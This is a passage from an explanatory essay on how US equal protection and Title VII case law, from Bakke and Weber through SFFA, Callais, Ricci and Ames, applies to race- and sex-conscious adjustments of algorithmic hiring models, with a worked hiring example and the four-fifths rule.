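If the agency instead adds weight for members of B, it is openly acting because of race, and strict scrutiny applies. So an agency that leaves a racial gap alone has much less to justify than one that tries to close it. Anti-subordination lawyers think this is backwards, while anti-classification lawyers think it is consistent, because in each case the court asks only whether the government sorted people by race. Race-neutral rules adopted for racial ends fall somewhere between these two cases, and they matter most when a developer chooses among several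 race-blind models.

### Diversity, from Bakke to Harvard

The medical school with reserved places also comes from a real case, Regents of the University of California v. Bakke (1978). The university's medical school at Davis set aside 16 of its 100 places for minority applicants. It argued that this would reduce the shortage of minority doctors, counter the effects of discrimination in society, send more doctors to underserved areas, and provide the educational benefits of a diverse class.

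Justice Lewis Powell, whose vote decided the case, rejected the first three aims. The school was young and could not point to discrimination of its own, and he thought an injury defined as societal discrimination might be "ageless in its reach into the past". He accepted the fourth aim but rejected reserving places as a way to achieve it. Four other justices would have upheld the programme as a remedy. Writing for them, Justice William Brennan warned against letting colour-blindness "become myopia which masks the reality" of how minorities lived, as reported in Bloomberg Government's *Conservative Justices Extend 'Colorblind Constitution' Embrace* (2026).

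Powell wrote only for himself, yet his opinion governed admissions for 45 years. Because of it, universities had to defend race-conscious admissions in court on the ground that they improved everyone's education, even if the universities privately cared about anti-subordination and wanted to improve a group's standing.

In 2003 the Court ruled on two admissions programmes at the University of Michigan. The undergraduate college ranked applicants on a 150-point scale and gave 20 points to members of underrepresented minorities. In Gratz v. Bollinger, the Court struck down this system because it awarded those points automatically. The law school also favoured minority applicants, but its staff read each file as a whole and assigned no points for race. In Grutter v. Bollinger, the Court upheld that programme, but it required such preferences to end at some point and said it expected them to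 be unnecessary in 25 years.

These two rulings were hard to apply to software, because a model cannot give weight to race without giving it a number. Some researchers hoped that a model with hundreds of inputs would count as holistic, since race would be only one factor among many. Ho and Xiang's *Affirmative Algorithms* considers it very unlikely that a court would agree. Michigan's undergraduate college had also considered grades, test scores, essays, residency and athletics, and it still lost. The paper adds that, taken to an extreme, the two cases might imply a right to a human decision. It also finds the distinction between them incoherent. Strict scrutiny requires the smallest effective use of race, and it is hard to see how a court could check this if nobody may quantify that use.

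The dispute lost most of its importance with Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard (SFFA, 2023). Harvard's application readers could consider race when giving an applicant an overall score, and the admissions committee could consider it again. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2023), race was decisive for a significant percentage of the Black and Hispanic applicants Harvard admitted. The University of North Carolina, the other defendant, let readers add a "plus" for race. Harvard lost 6–2 and North Carolina lost 6–3.

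Chief Justice Roberts found that the universities' goals, such as training future leaders, were too vague for a court to measure. He also found that favouring some applicants disadvantaged others, because the number of places was fixed. In his view, the programmes also treated race as a sign of how a person thinks, and they had no clear end point. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected his or her life, as long as they judge the applicant on individual qualities and experience. The Court did not decide whether military academies may consider race in admissions.

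The loss of diversity as a justification had a limited effect on public agencies' hiring models, though. Ho and Xiang had already pointed out that, outside higher education, the Court let a public body favour a group only to remedy past discrimination that the body could trace to itself.

### Remedies for identified discrimination

The rules on remedies come largely from disputes over public contracts. Richmond, Virginia, required its main building contractors to subcontract at least 30% of each contract's value to minority-owned firms. About half of the city's residents were Black, but minority-owned firms had received less than 1% of its main contracts. The Court struck the plan down in City of Richmond v. J. A. Croson Co. (1989). It reasoned that comparing contracts with the general population was weak evidence of discrimination, because most residents do not run building firms. The city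 had also not identified who had discriminated, and its plan covered groups, such as Aleuts, that nobody suggested it had ever excluded.

Richmond needed to compare minority-owned firms' share of the contract money with their share of the firms that were qualified and willing to do the work. Suppose they made up 8% of those firms and received 5% of the money. The gap would be 3 percentage points, whereas a comparison with the population would give about 45. A 3-point gap may still be evidence of discrimination, but it supports a much smaller remedy than a 30% quota.

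Adarand Constructors v. Peña (1995) applied strict scrutiny to racial classifications in federal programmes too, even when their purpose was benign. *Affirmative Algorithms* stresses that the Court did not deny that such a classification could be benign. The Court thought judges needed a searching test to identify the benign ones.

Cities and federal agencies responded by commissioning "disparity studies", which compare the contracts that minority-owned firms win with the number of qualified firms. Some then set numerical targets, or treated a minority-owned firm's bid as lower than it was. Courts threw out many of these programmes for weak evidence. In 2008 a federal appeals court struck down a Defense Department programme that adjusted bids in this way, but it objected to the studies behind the programme, not to the use of different thresholds. The ruling left open the possibility of explicit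 numerical preferences in contracting, which Gratz had ruled out for universities.

### Louisiana v. Callais

In *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026), a voting case, the Supreme Court restated the rules on remedies for every public body. Louisiana has six seats in the US House of Representatives, and about a third of its residents are Black. After the 2020 census, the legislature drew a map with one majority-Black district. Black voters sued under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act, which since 1982 has banned voting rules that leave a racial group with less opportunity than other voters to elect representatives of its choice. In 2022 a federal judge held that the map probably violated Section 2 because it lacked a second majority-Black district.

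Louisiana appealed without success. The legislature expected the judge to impose a map, so it drew its own, with a second majority-Black district that ran about 250 miles from Shreveport to Baton Rouge. It chose this route to protect Republican incumbents, including House Speaker Mike Johnson. Another group of voters, who described themselves as non-Black, then sued in a different federal court. They argued that the new map sorted people by race, and they won.

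On 29 April 2026, the Supreme Court agreed with them by six votes to three. Justice Samuel Alito began from the rule that the Constitution "almost never" lets government discriminate by race. He repeated SFFA's statement that the Court's precedents had identified only two compelling interests. One is avoiding imminent and serious danger in prisons, such as a race riot. The other is remedying specific, identified instances of past discrimination that violated the Constitution or a statute.

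A public body that relies on the second interest must meet two conditions, which Alito took from Shaw v. Hunt (1996) and, through it, from Croson:

1. It must identify the particular discrimination it wants to remedy and determine the precise scope of the injury. Past discrimination "in a particular industry or region" is too general, and so are "the effects of societal discrimination".
2. It must have a strong basis in evidence for concluding that its remedy is necessary.

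Louisiana defended its map as compliance with the Voting Rights Act, not as a remedy of this kind. For over thirty years, the Court had assumed without deciding that obeying the Act could justify using race. Alito held that complying with Section 2 can be a compelling interest, but only "as properly construed". The Fifteenth Amendment, which the Act enforces, bans only intentional discrimination in voting. He therefore read Section 2 to impose liability only when the evidence strongly suggests that a state gave minority voters less opportunity because of their race.

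The Black voters in the first lawsuit had not shown this, because they had no alternative map that met all of Louisiana's political aims, and their evidence that Black and white residents voted differently did not separate race from party. (Alito also ruled that challengers may not use race in drawing such a map, which bears on how developers search for alternative models.) Section 2 had therefore never required the second district, so Louisiana had no compelling reason to create it. Alito called the state's attempt to satisfy the first judge "understandable" but held it unconstitutional.

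Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, asked readers to imagine a circular district in the middle of a rectangular state. Nine in ten of its residents are Black and vote Democratic, while the five districts around it are 90% white and vote Republican. The legislature cuts the circle into six slices and attaches each to a white district. Black residents can still vote but can no longer elect anyone they want. Under the new test, she wrote, the state need only say it wanted six Republican seats, and no challenger could draw a map that meets that goal and has a majority-Black district.

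Kagan argued that Congress had considered and rejected an intent test in 1982 because states had so often suppressed Black votes with rules that never mentioned race. Louisiana had 130,000 registered Black voters in 1896 and 1,342 in 1904, after it adopted such rules. The majority replied that it required only a strong inference of intent, not proof. In Just Security's *Bang, Bang, Bang* (2026), the law professor Pamela Karlan doubts that this difference matters much. She also disputes the claim that Congress cannot ban "mere disparate impact" in voting. The Court had ruled that a literacy test was constitutional unless a state had adopted it to exclude Black voters, yet it later let Congress outlaw literacy tests nationwide.

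Part of Kagan's dissent is relevant to the complaint that anti-subordination has no natural end. She pointed out that a Section 2 claim had always required a minority community to live close together and the majority to vote against its candidates. Claims would therefore fail as neighbourhoods mixed and voting patterns converged, and successful ones had already become rarer each decade. These requirements are a more principled stopping rule than a fixed number of years. The majority cited higher Black registration and turnout as reasons to narrow the law now, a decision Kagan thought belonged to Congress.

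She also said that the Court's holding under the Fourteenth Amendment was nothing new, since a state had always needed a compelling interest to draw districts by race. She seems right about that, and a city planning a race-based remedy in 1996 faced much the same two conditions. Louisiana's loss is a warning to other public bodies. The state used race after a federal judge had told it that the law probably required this, and it lost because the judge had misread the law. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) predicts challenges to existing majority-minority districts as well. The Justice Department has since cited Callais against disparate impact rules outside voting.

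### "Our colorblind Constitution"

Five weeks later, in an unsigned order in *Allen v. Milligan* (2 June 2026), the Supreme Court said in broader terms that *Callais* had resolved a tension between voting-rights claims and "our colorblind Constitution".

The order concerned Alabama. Courts had told the state to provide a second district where Black voters could elect a candidate of their choice, but in 2023 it adopted a map with only one majority-Black district. After an 11-day trial with 51 witnesses, a lower court found that the state had intentionally diluted Black votes, and it reaffirmed that finding after Callais. The Supreme Court put the ruling on hold, again with three dissents. It held that Alabama was likely to win because the lower court had not presumed that the legislature acted in good faith and had treated a legal disagreement as proof of racial hostility.

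Together with Callais, this shows how much can depend on whether a government admits to using race. Louisiana lost after openly drawing a district to give Black voters a majority, while Alabama denied any racial aim and kept its map as the case continued. Supporters of anti-classification can answer that a court does not need to presume anything about a state that announces its use of race. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, in dissent, thought there was more than enough evidence of Alabama's racial purpose.

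It is unclear how much weight to give the word "colorblind". Josh Blackman, a law professor quoted by Bloomberg Government, takes the recent rulings to mean that government must disregard race even when it says it is trying to help minorities. Nikolas Bowie of Harvard objects that Harlan used the word against segregation, while the Court used it to leave in place a map that a trial court had found discriminatory. The order was provisional, and the Court did not need the word to decide it. Taken literally, the word is also inaccurate, since Callais itself still allows some uses of race. But lower-court judges will notice that the Court now says the Constitution must be colour-blind, which no majority opinion in Brennan's day had said.

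### A looser test for sex

When a public body classifies people by sex, courts apply intermediate scrutiny, which requires the classification to be substantially related to an important aim. Craig v. Boren (1976), which established the test, struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. In the state's statistics, 2% of young men and 0.18% of young women had been arrested for drunk driving. Young men were eleven times as likely to be arrested, but the law also restricted the 98% who were not. A public agency that wants its model to use sex because men and women differ on average has to show why Craig does not rule this out.

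The test is easier to meet for measures that compensate women. In Califano v. Webster (1977), the Court upheld a pension formula that let women leave out three more low-earning years than men, because the formula made up for past discrimination in the job market. In Mississippi University for Women v. Hogan (1982), the Court rejected Mississippi's defence of a women-only nursing school as compensation, because women already earned over 90% of the state's nursing degrees and so had no disadvantage in nursing to compensate for. In United States v. Virginia (1996), the Court demanded an "exceedingly persuasive justification" for treating the sexes differently, but repeated that government may compensate women for particular economic disabilities.

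If a state ran a training scheme for engineers, a model that gave female applicants some extra weight might be constitutional if women had long been kept out of the field. The state would need evidence of that exclusion, but probably not proof that it had broken the law itself. The same weight in a nursing scheme would almost certainly be unconstitutional. The looser constitutional test for sex classifications helps less with a public employer's hiring model, because Title VII protects men and women as fully as it protects racial groups.

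Justice John Paul Stevens complained in Adarand that government could now help women more easily than Black Americans, although the Equal Protection Clause was written mainly to protect people freed from slavery. An anti-classification lawyer might agree that this is inconsistent and propose strict scrutiny for both race and sex classifications.

### A public agency that adds weight for race

Suppose a state agency has the 400 jobs and 1,000 applicants of the hiring example, and groups A and B are racial groups. It ranks applicants by p + w·b, with w set at 0.4, and so hires 200 from each group. The weight openly classifies people by race, as would separate cut-offs for A and B. Whether the Constitution allows the weight then depends on the agency's reason for using it.

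| Reason for the weight | Likely answer under equal protection |
|---|---|
| Group B went to worse schools | No, because this is societal discrimination |
| A diverse staff makes better decisions | No, because the Court accepted diversity only for universities, and SFFA largely ended that |
| The public trusts police officers who resemble it | Doubtful: a federal appeals court accepted a similar argument from Chicago in 2003, but it is not among the interests listed in SFFA |
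| Using race makes the scores more accurate | Very doubtful, since accuracy is not on the list either |
| The agency's own managers discriminated against B | Possibly, with strong evidence and a remedy of matching size |

In 2020, Ho and Xiang proposed that developers stop relying on the university cases and turn to the contracting cases in the last row, which allow the use of numbers. An agency would measure how much of a gap its own discrimination had caused, then adjust the model by only that amount. This would also determine how large the correction should be, which fairness research usually leaves to the developer.

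In a hypothetical case, a state agency trains a model on its supervisors' ratings of staff, and the model scores group B 15 points below group A on average. The agency compares a sample of ratings with records of completed work and finds that supervisors marked B's members 6 points too low for the same output. The other 9 points reflect schooling and experience. Under the proposal, the agency could add 6 points to B's scores but not 15.

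Ho and Xiang expected objections from both sides. An anti-subordination lawyer would say that the remedy leaves most of the gap in place, and they conceded that many harms would go uncorrected because nobody could trace them to the body using the model. For example, an agency that trains its model on a technology company's hiring data would risk repeating the company's bias but would struggle to show that the agency itself was responsible for that bias. To critics who feared overcorrection, they replied that a measured adjustment is less likely to go too far than one chosen by intuition. They also warned that the courts might adopt strict anti-classification in contracting too, which would make even this kind of adjustment suspect.

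SFFA and Callais support the first half of Ho and Xiang's argument, since remedying identified discrimination is now nearly the only justification left. But they also require that the past discrimination violated the Constitution or a statute, which rules out one of the paper's own examples. Ho and Xiang suggested that Michigan might have justified its 20 points by showing that preferences for the children of alumni had disadvantaged minority applicants by about that much. Such preferences may be unfair, but a university cannot now claim to be remedying them unless they were unlawful. Michigan would have to point to something like deliberate exclusion.

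The paper also drew on Croson's remark that a city could act if it had been a "passive participant" in a discriminatory market. Callais does not reject that idea. But discrimination across an industry or region is ruled out as too general a justification, so an agency would have to show whose discrimination it had paid for and how much harm this did. Federal housing policy of the 1940s and 1950s, another example in the paper, was the government's own conduct, but it would be extremely difficult to determine "the precise scope of the injury" to people who apply for jobs today.

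The 6-point adjustment fits the rulings better. The agency itself marked people down by race, which violates Title VII, and the study measured by how much. The agency can also drop the adjustment once it retrains the model on fair ratings. An opponent would object that the points go to new applicants whom those supervisors never rated. The agency could answer that the supervisors' bias still lowers these applicants' scores through the model, so the adjustment stops a present wrong rather than compensating for an old one.

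A harder objection is that the agency may not need to use race at all. If it has good records of completed work, it can train the model on those and discard the ratings. Strict scrutiny requires serious consideration of race-neutral alternatives, so a court would probably require the agency to do this. The adjustment is easiest to defend when the agency has enough good records to measure the average bias but too few to train a new model, for instance if only 300 of 10,000 files include them. That could happen, but only in a narrow range of cases, and neither SFFA nor Callais involved anything like it.

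Ho and Xiang also hoped that the contracting cases would encourage public bodies to study their own bias. Public bodies may now have an incentive not to. To justify the 6 points, the agency has to gather strong evidence that it broke the law, and the employees its supervisors marked down could use that evidence to sue it.

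## When may a US employer change a selection method to help a group?

Title VII forbids private and public employers to discriminate against any individual "because of" race or sex. In 1976 the Supreme Court held that it protects white workers on the same terms as Black workers. A remedial preference is an advantage that an employer gives a group to correct its disadvantage. The Court upheld one such preference in 1979 and another in 1987, even though Title VII, read literally, rules them all out. Neither employer had to prove that it had broken the law itself. In principle, then, a private employer has more freedom to use these preferences than a state agency, which the Equal Protection Clause also binds.

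### Two plans the Supreme Court upheld

In 1974, only five of the 273 skilled craftworkers at Kaiser Aluminum's plant in Gramercy, Louisiana, were Black, while about 39% of the area's workforce was Black. Kaiser had hired only people with craft experience for these jobs, and the craft unions had long excluded Black workers. The company and the steelworkers' union agreed to train the plant's own production workers for craft jobs. They would choose trainees by seniority, but half the places would go to Black workers until the Black share of craftworkers matched that of the local workforce. In the first year, seven Black and six white workers became trainees. Brian Weber, a white worker with more seniority than some of the Black trainees, sued.

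In United Steelworkers v. Weber (1979), the Supreme Court conceded that Weber's literal reading of Title VII was "not without force" but ruled against him. Justice Brennan's majority opinion, reproduced by FindLaw, relied on the statute's "spirit". He wrote that Congress had acted because Black workers were confined to a shrinking pool of unskilled jobs, and that Kaiser's plan, like the statute, was meant to "break down old patterns of racial segregation and hierarchy". He also cited section 703(j), which says that nothing in Title VII shall "require" an employer to grant preferences because of a racial imbalance. He reasoned that Congress could have written "require or permit" if it had meant to ban voluntary preferences too. The first argument is an anti-subordination argument, although Brennan did not call it that. The second is weaker, because Congress had no need to add "permit" if Title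 VII's main ban on discrimination already covered preferences.

*Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987) extended the ruling to sex and to a public employer, although the parties raised no constitutional issue. Men held all 238 skilled craft jobs at the transport agency of Santa Clara County, California. Seven applicants for a job as road dispatcher scored high enough at interview to be eligible, including Paul Johnson with 75 and Diane Joyce with 73. A second panel recommended Johnson, though one of its members had called Joyce a "rebel-rousing, skirt-wearing person". The agency's director, who could choose any of the seven, chose Joyce after considering qualifications, scores and the agency's affirmative action plan together. The Court upheld his choice six to three.

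The two cases set three conditions for a voluntary plan:

1. There must be a manifest imbalance in a kind of job that has traditionally been segregated. If the job requires special training, the employer must compare its staff with the people who have that training, not with the whole population.
2. The plan must not harm other workers unnecessarily. Kaiser dismissed nobody and left half the training places open to white workers. Johnson kept his job, pay and seniority, and became a dispatcher himself in 1983.
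3. The plan must be temporary, which means that it aims to attain a balance and not to maintain one.

The third condition still allows plans that last a long time. If Kaiser's plant had kept 273 craftworkers, and seven Black trainees a year had replaced white workers who left, Black workers would have taken more than 14 years to reach 39% of the craft workforce. Santa Clara County's plan had no end date. The Court accepted this because the plan reserved no jobs for women and its targets were modest. In 1982, for example, the agency hoped to hire three women for 55 skilled craft openings.

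The Court also placed the burden of proof on the worker who challenges a plan. It refused to require employers to show that they had probably discriminated, because few companies would collect evidence that others could use to sue them. Public bodies now face that problem under the Constitution.

Suppose again that the company in the hiring example already employs 1,000 people, 300 of them from group B. B supplies 40% of the applicants but only 32% of those who would succeed in the job (170 of 530). If the job requires special training, the company's 30% should be compared with the 32%. That gap of two percentage points is far smaller than the gaps at Kaiser or in Santa Clara County, so the company probably could not justify a plan. It would have a much better case if only 20 of its 1,000 employees came from B and employers had long kept B out of the occupation.

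Even then, equal true positive rates would be easier to defend than equal selection rates. Equal selection rates give B 160 jobs because B makes up 40% of applicants, whatever their qualifications, and the Court in Johnson warned against "blind hiring by the numbers". Equal true positive rates, which give B 138 jobs, at least depend on how many people in each group would succeed. But neither rule is much like Joyce's promotion. She and Johnson were two points apart at interview, a much smaller difference than the one between high and medium scorers. Both rules also effectively fix the number of hires from each group, so the company would probably need an explicit stopping point.

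### The ban on adjusted scores

In 1991 Congress banned the most direct way to carry out such a plan, which was to adjust test scores by group. During the 1980s the US Employment Service, a network of public job centres, had promoted "within-group scoring" of its general aptitude test. Local offices reported each applicant's percentile rank within one of three groups (Black, Hispanic and everyone else). Employers therefore saw the same score for two people at the 70th percentile of different groups, even if one had answered more questions correctly. Critics called this "race-norming".

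In the hiring example, B's medium scorers rank below the top 25% of their group but within the top 50%. Many of A's high scorers fall in the same range within A, so within-group scoring would rate them as equal to B's medium scorers. An employer who hired the top 40% of the adjusted list would take 240 people from A and 160 from B, the same numbers as under equal selection rates.

*Fairness in Employment Testing* (1989), a report by a committee of the National Academy of Sciences, defended adjusted scores because the aptitude test predicted performance only modestly and its errors fell more heavily on capable Black and Hispanic applicants. Hardt and colleagues made a similar argument 27 years later.

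Congress was not persuaded, and section 703(l) of Title VII now forbids employers to adjust the scores of employment-related tests, use different cut-offs or otherwise alter the results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It has no exception for good motives or affirmative action plans. If the scores in the hiring example come from a test, both adjusted rules are unlawful, even if the company's imbalance is as bad as Kaiser's.

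It is less clear what counts as a test. The law professor Pauline Kim suggests in *Race-Aware Algorithms* (2022) that a model might fall outside the ban if it scores the kind of information found on a résumé rather than answers to set tasks. An online reasoning game would then count as a test, but a résumé filter would not. This is an odd distinction, since an applicant can be rejected because of either one. It may not help employers much, because Kim expects courts to be suspicious of any adjustment that aims at fixed proportions, whether or not section 703(l) applies.

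The ban would probably not have affected Joyce's promotion, because the agency did not raise her score from 73 to 75. It considered her sex when it chose among people it had already found eligible.

### New Haven discards a promotion test

Employers also wanted to know what they could do after a test had produced a large gap. In 2003, 118 firefighters in New Haven, Connecticut, took exams for promotion to lieutenant or captain. The Supreme Court recounted in *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) that the exams were infrequent and that many candidates had studied for months at considerable cost. On the lieutenant's exam, 25 of 43 white candidates passed (58%), compared with 6 of 19 Black candidates (32%), an impact ratio of 0.54. The city had eight vacancies for lieutenants, and all ten candidates eligible to fill them were white. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate impact suit.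 A group of firefighters who had passed, all but one of them white, then sued for disparate treatment.

The firefighters won by five votes to four. The Court held that the city had rejected the exam results because of the race of those who had succeeded. An employer may do this only with a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact. Neither fear of a lawsuit nor a large gap between racial groups' results is enough. New Haven also needed strong evidence that its exams were unrelated to the job, or that it had refused an equally good alternative with a smaller gap, and the Court found no strong evidence of either.

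By the same reasoning, the company in the hiring example could not easily justify throwing out the blind model's results. The model's impact ratio of 0.50 is slightly worse than New Haven's, but its scores predict success equally well in both groups. The company would have a stronger case if it discovered that ratings from biased supervisors had distorted the scores, and it had reliable records of completed work to use instead. Even then, under *Ricci*, the company could discard the scores and start again, but it could not keep them and lower the cut-off for B.

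New Haven might also have grouped similar scores into bands, so that more minority candidates tied for the top places. Employers often use bands because a difference of a point or two may mean nothing. But the Court said that adopting them after seeing the results, to improve minority candidates' positions, would violate the ban on adjusting scores.

### Does Ricci stop a company from fixing a biased model?

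An employer has much more freedom before anyone takes the test. In *Ricci*, the Court said an employer may consider how to design a test that gives people of every race a fair opportunity. Kim notes that the Court also seemed to approve of two race-conscious steps in New Haven's process. The test's designers had deliberately consulted a disproportionate number of minority firefighters, and every panel for the oral exam included minority members.

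Suppose the company uses a test with a timed vocabulary section that screens out many people from B but does not improve the test's predictions of success. If the company drops the section before the next round, everyone takes the same test and faces the same cut-off. The change does not have to meet the conditions in Weber and Johnson, because it gives no one a preference. Section 703(l) does not apply either, because there are no results yet to alter.

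Lawyers disagree about whether the same freedom covers a model that a company changes because an audit found a racial gap. Kim argues that it generally does, because the people harmed in *Ricci* had prepared for a particular exam in reliance on the city's promise to use it, while future applicants have no right to an employer's old criteria. Kim cites *Duffy v. Wolle* (1997), in which a man lost a job to a woman after the employer had advertised nationally to attract a more diverse pool. A federal appeals court held that having to compete with a larger pool of qualified people was not a harm the law recognises.

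Kim's second argument, which is specific to machine learning, is that there is no single correct model that a fairer one departs from. Even removing one person's record from the training data can change the prediction for somebody else. A rejected applicant therefore cannot easily show that he would have got the job if the developer had ignored race. This is persuasive for applicants near the cut-off, but less so for someone whom almost every plausible model would have ranked near the top. It is also less persuasive when a company replaced a finished model only because of who would be hired.

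The Justice Department reads *Ricci* much more broadly. Its Office of Legal Counsel says in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The office cites a passage from *Callais* and Justice Alito's dissent from the Court's refusal to hear a school admissions case. The dissent is not binding, and *Callais* concerned a state that had sorted voters by race.

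Parts of the *Ricci* opinion support each side. Kim stresses the "high, and justified, expectations" of the firefighters who had taken the exam. If the only injury was to those expectations, changing a résumé-screening model would rarely injure anyone, because nobody spends months studying for it. But the Court also referred to an employee's legitimate expectation "not to be judged on the basis of race", and next year's applicants have that expectation too. The broad reading has a bigger problem, because if any change made for racial balance is discrimination, it is hard to see why the Court let employers consider race when they design a test.

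On Kim's view, the legal risk of a repair depends heavily on its timing. A company that changes its model for next year's applicants is fairly safe, provided it can give reasons for the change other than reaching a racial target. If it has already offered jobs to this year's 400 successful applicants and withdraws the offers because of the racial gap, it repeats New Haven's mistake. Rescoring this year's 1,000 applicants before telling anyone the results falls in between. As of 2022, Kim had found no case law on such repairs. The same dispute affects developers who search for a fairer model before deploying one.

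A lawsuit against Philadelphia raises a similar question about human decisions. Bloomberg Government's *White Philadelphia Police Officers Sue City Over DEI Policies* (2026) reports that five white officers challenged a promotion policy called the "Rule of Five" in February 2026. In the civil service, such a rule typically lets managers pick any of the five highest-ranked candidates. That wording is neutral, but the officers say that the policy is meant to increase the number of minority and female supervisors and that they lost promotions because of the city's diversity policies.

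### Are Weber and Johnson still good law?

Workers like these can now get to trial more easily. Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman who worked for Ohio's youth prison agency, lost a promotion to a lesbian woman and then lost her own post to a gay man. Several federal appeals courts had required plaintiffs from a majority group to show "background circumstances", such as evidence that their employer was unusual in discriminating against the majority. The law firm Littler reports that the Supreme Court unanimously abolished that requirement on 5 June 2025, in Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services. The Court held that Title VII protects every individual equally, whatever group they belong to.

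This matters little for the two adjusted hiring rules, because a rejected high scorer in A could point to the separate cut-offs. It matters more when an employer denies that race played any part, or says that it only redesigned a test, because a white applicant can now rely on the same kind of circumstantial evidence as a Black applicant.

Ames did not involve an affirmative action plan, but it strengthens the case against Weber and Johnson. Critics ask why, if Title VII protects every individual equally, an imbalance in the workforce should allow an employer to prefer some individuals over others. Weber also put the spirit of the statute above its words, which the present Court rarely does. Alito wrote in Callais that the Court once "often paid insufficient attention to the language of statutory provisions". Justice Neil Gorsuch, concurring in SFFA, argued that Title VI forbids treating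 a person worse even partly because of race, whatever the motive, and linked its wording to Title VII's. The Office of Legal Counsel lists these objections, but only as what "some might argue". Critics can add that in 1991 Congress made it unlawful for race to be even one motivating factor in an employment decision.

Defenders reply that only the Supreme Court can overrule Weber and Johnson, and it has not. In SFFA, the Court interpreted the Constitution and Title VI, and it had already rejected, in Johnson, the claim that Title VI and Title VII have the same scope. Ames concerned what a worker must show at the start of a case. Under Johnson, a man or a white worker could already make that showing, and the only question was whether the employer's plan was a sufficient answer.

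Defenders also point out that Congress has never overturned Weber, although it changed the law within two years of a 1976 ruling that excluded pregnancy from Title VII. The 1991 Act rewrote much of Title VII but stated that its amendments did not affect affirmative action "in accordance with the law". That phrase doesn't settle what the law allows, but it would be an unlikely way to overturn a well-known precedent. Justice Stevens thought Weber was wrong because he believed Congress had meant Title VII to be neutral, but he followed it in Johnson and joined the majority because he thought stability in the law mattered more.

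The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, considered part of this question in *Massey v. Borough of Bergenfield* (2026). In 2019, Bergenfield, New Jersey, passed over its white deputy police chief, Christopher Massey, and promoted Mustafa Rabboh, an Arab Muslim captain. The council members who voted for Rabboh admitted that they had considered his race and religion. One testified that he preferred Rabboh partly because "he's a minority". Massey sued under state law and the Equal Protection Clause, not Title VII, but the state law's relevant wording is the same as Title VII's. The court predicted that New Jersey's judges would follow *Ames*, and sent the case to trial.

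The town defended its choice partly on grounds of diversity. The Third Circuit replied that the "naked invocation of a diversity preference" is not a legitimate reason for an employment decision. The Office of Legal Counsel later quoted this sentence without the words "naked invocation", which makes the ruling sound broader than it was. The judges also said that a jury might still find the council's remarks about diversity innocuous. The ruling fits the court's earlier reading of Weber in Taxman v. Piscataway (1996), which held that a school board could not lay off a white teacher instead of an equally qualified Black colleague for the sake of diversity, because Weber covers only plans that remedy discrimination or its effects.

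Nine months after Ames, the court in *Massey* repeated that a valid affirmative action plan "is considered nondiscriminatory", quoting Shea v. Kerry (2015), in which another federal appeals court had upheld a State Department plan under Johnson. Bergenfield's policy failed because the version before the court contained no finding of racial imbalance, no goal for correcting one and no standards for reaching it. The court did not have to decide whether a better plan would have succeeded.

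Weber and Johnson therefore still bind the lower courts, where a private employer with a severe, documented imbalance and a modest plan can rely on them. But relying on them would be risky for a hiring model that the company expects to use for years, because the present Supreme Court seems unlikely to extend either case and might well overrule both.

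## Are US employers and AI vendors still liable for unequal results?

Weber and Johnson concern voluntary affirmative action by employers. Disparate impact law can force an employer to drop a selection method because it harms a group, even if nobody intended the harm. Federal agencies began to abandon this law in 2025, and in June 2026 the Justice Department declared their long-standing reading of it unconstitutional. But disparate impact liability is still part of Title VII, and job applicants are relying on it in a lawsuit against Workday, whose software screens applications for thousands of employers.

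### From Griggs to the 1991 Act

Duke Power, the company in Griggs, used a high school diploma and a standardised intelligence test to decide who could have its better jobs. The lower courts found no intent to discriminate. The Supreme Court ruled against the company anyway, because neither requirement was "significantly related to successful job performance" and because Congress had been concerned with "the consequences of employment practices, not simply the motivation".

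In 1989 the Court made these claims harder to win. Wards Cove Packing Co. v. Atonio concerned an Alaskan salmon company whose cannery workers were mostly non-white and whose other staff were mostly white. The Court held that this contrast was not enough and that the workers had to identify the particular hiring practice that caused it. Otherwise, it reasoned, the "only practicable option" for many employers would be racial quotas. The Court also held that an employer only had to produce some evidence of a business reason. The workers then had to persuade the judge that the reason was inadequate.

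Congress reversed the second holding in the Civil Rights Act of 1991 and put the burden of persuasion on the employer. The employer now loses if the evidence on whether a test predicts good work is evenly balanced, whereas it would have won under Wards Cove. Workers must still identify a particular practice unless they show that the parts of a decision process cannot be separated for analysis, in which case the court may treat the whole process as one practice. This exception could help someone who challenges a machine-learning model, which may combine hundreds of inputs in ways that even its developer cannot separate.

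Applied to the hiring example, the three steps of a claim now work as follows.

| Who must prove it | What they must prove | Evidence in the hiring example |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | A particular practice causes a disparate impact | The model selects 50% of A and 25% of B |
| Employer | The practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity | 80% of high scorers succeed, against 50% of medium and 20% of low scorers |
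| Rejected applicant | The employer refuses an alternative that works as well with a smaller gap | Another model that finds about 320 good workers and selects more people from B |

The company would probably win at the second step, so the case would depend on whether the applicant could find such a model.

### The four-fifths rule

The Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal bodies adopted in 1978, include a rule of thumb for the first step. Agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of disparate impact if it is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate. In the hiring example, A's rate is 50%, so the threshold is 40%, and B's rate of 25% falls below it.

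With only 400 jobs, the company would have to hire 140 people from B and 260 from A to pass. The impact ratio would then be 0.81, and the company could expect 308 successes instead of 320.

The ratio is unreliable when few people apply. If an employer hires three of ten applicants from group A and two of ten from group B, the ratio is 0.67, but one more hire from group B would make the rates equal. In large pools, a ratio above 0.8 can still reflect a real difference. The 260 and 140 hires give rates of 43% and 35%, a gap of about 2.6 standard deviations, and courts often become suspicious of a gap of two or three. The guidelines allow for both problems, so the four-fifths rule alone does not determine whether an employer has broken the law.

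Failing the rule also does not entitle the company to use separate cut-offs for different groups, which section 703(l) forbids if the scores come from a test. But the rule gives employers a number to aim at, which critics of disparate impact law consider one of its dangers.

### Evidence of a hidden motive, or a wrong in itself

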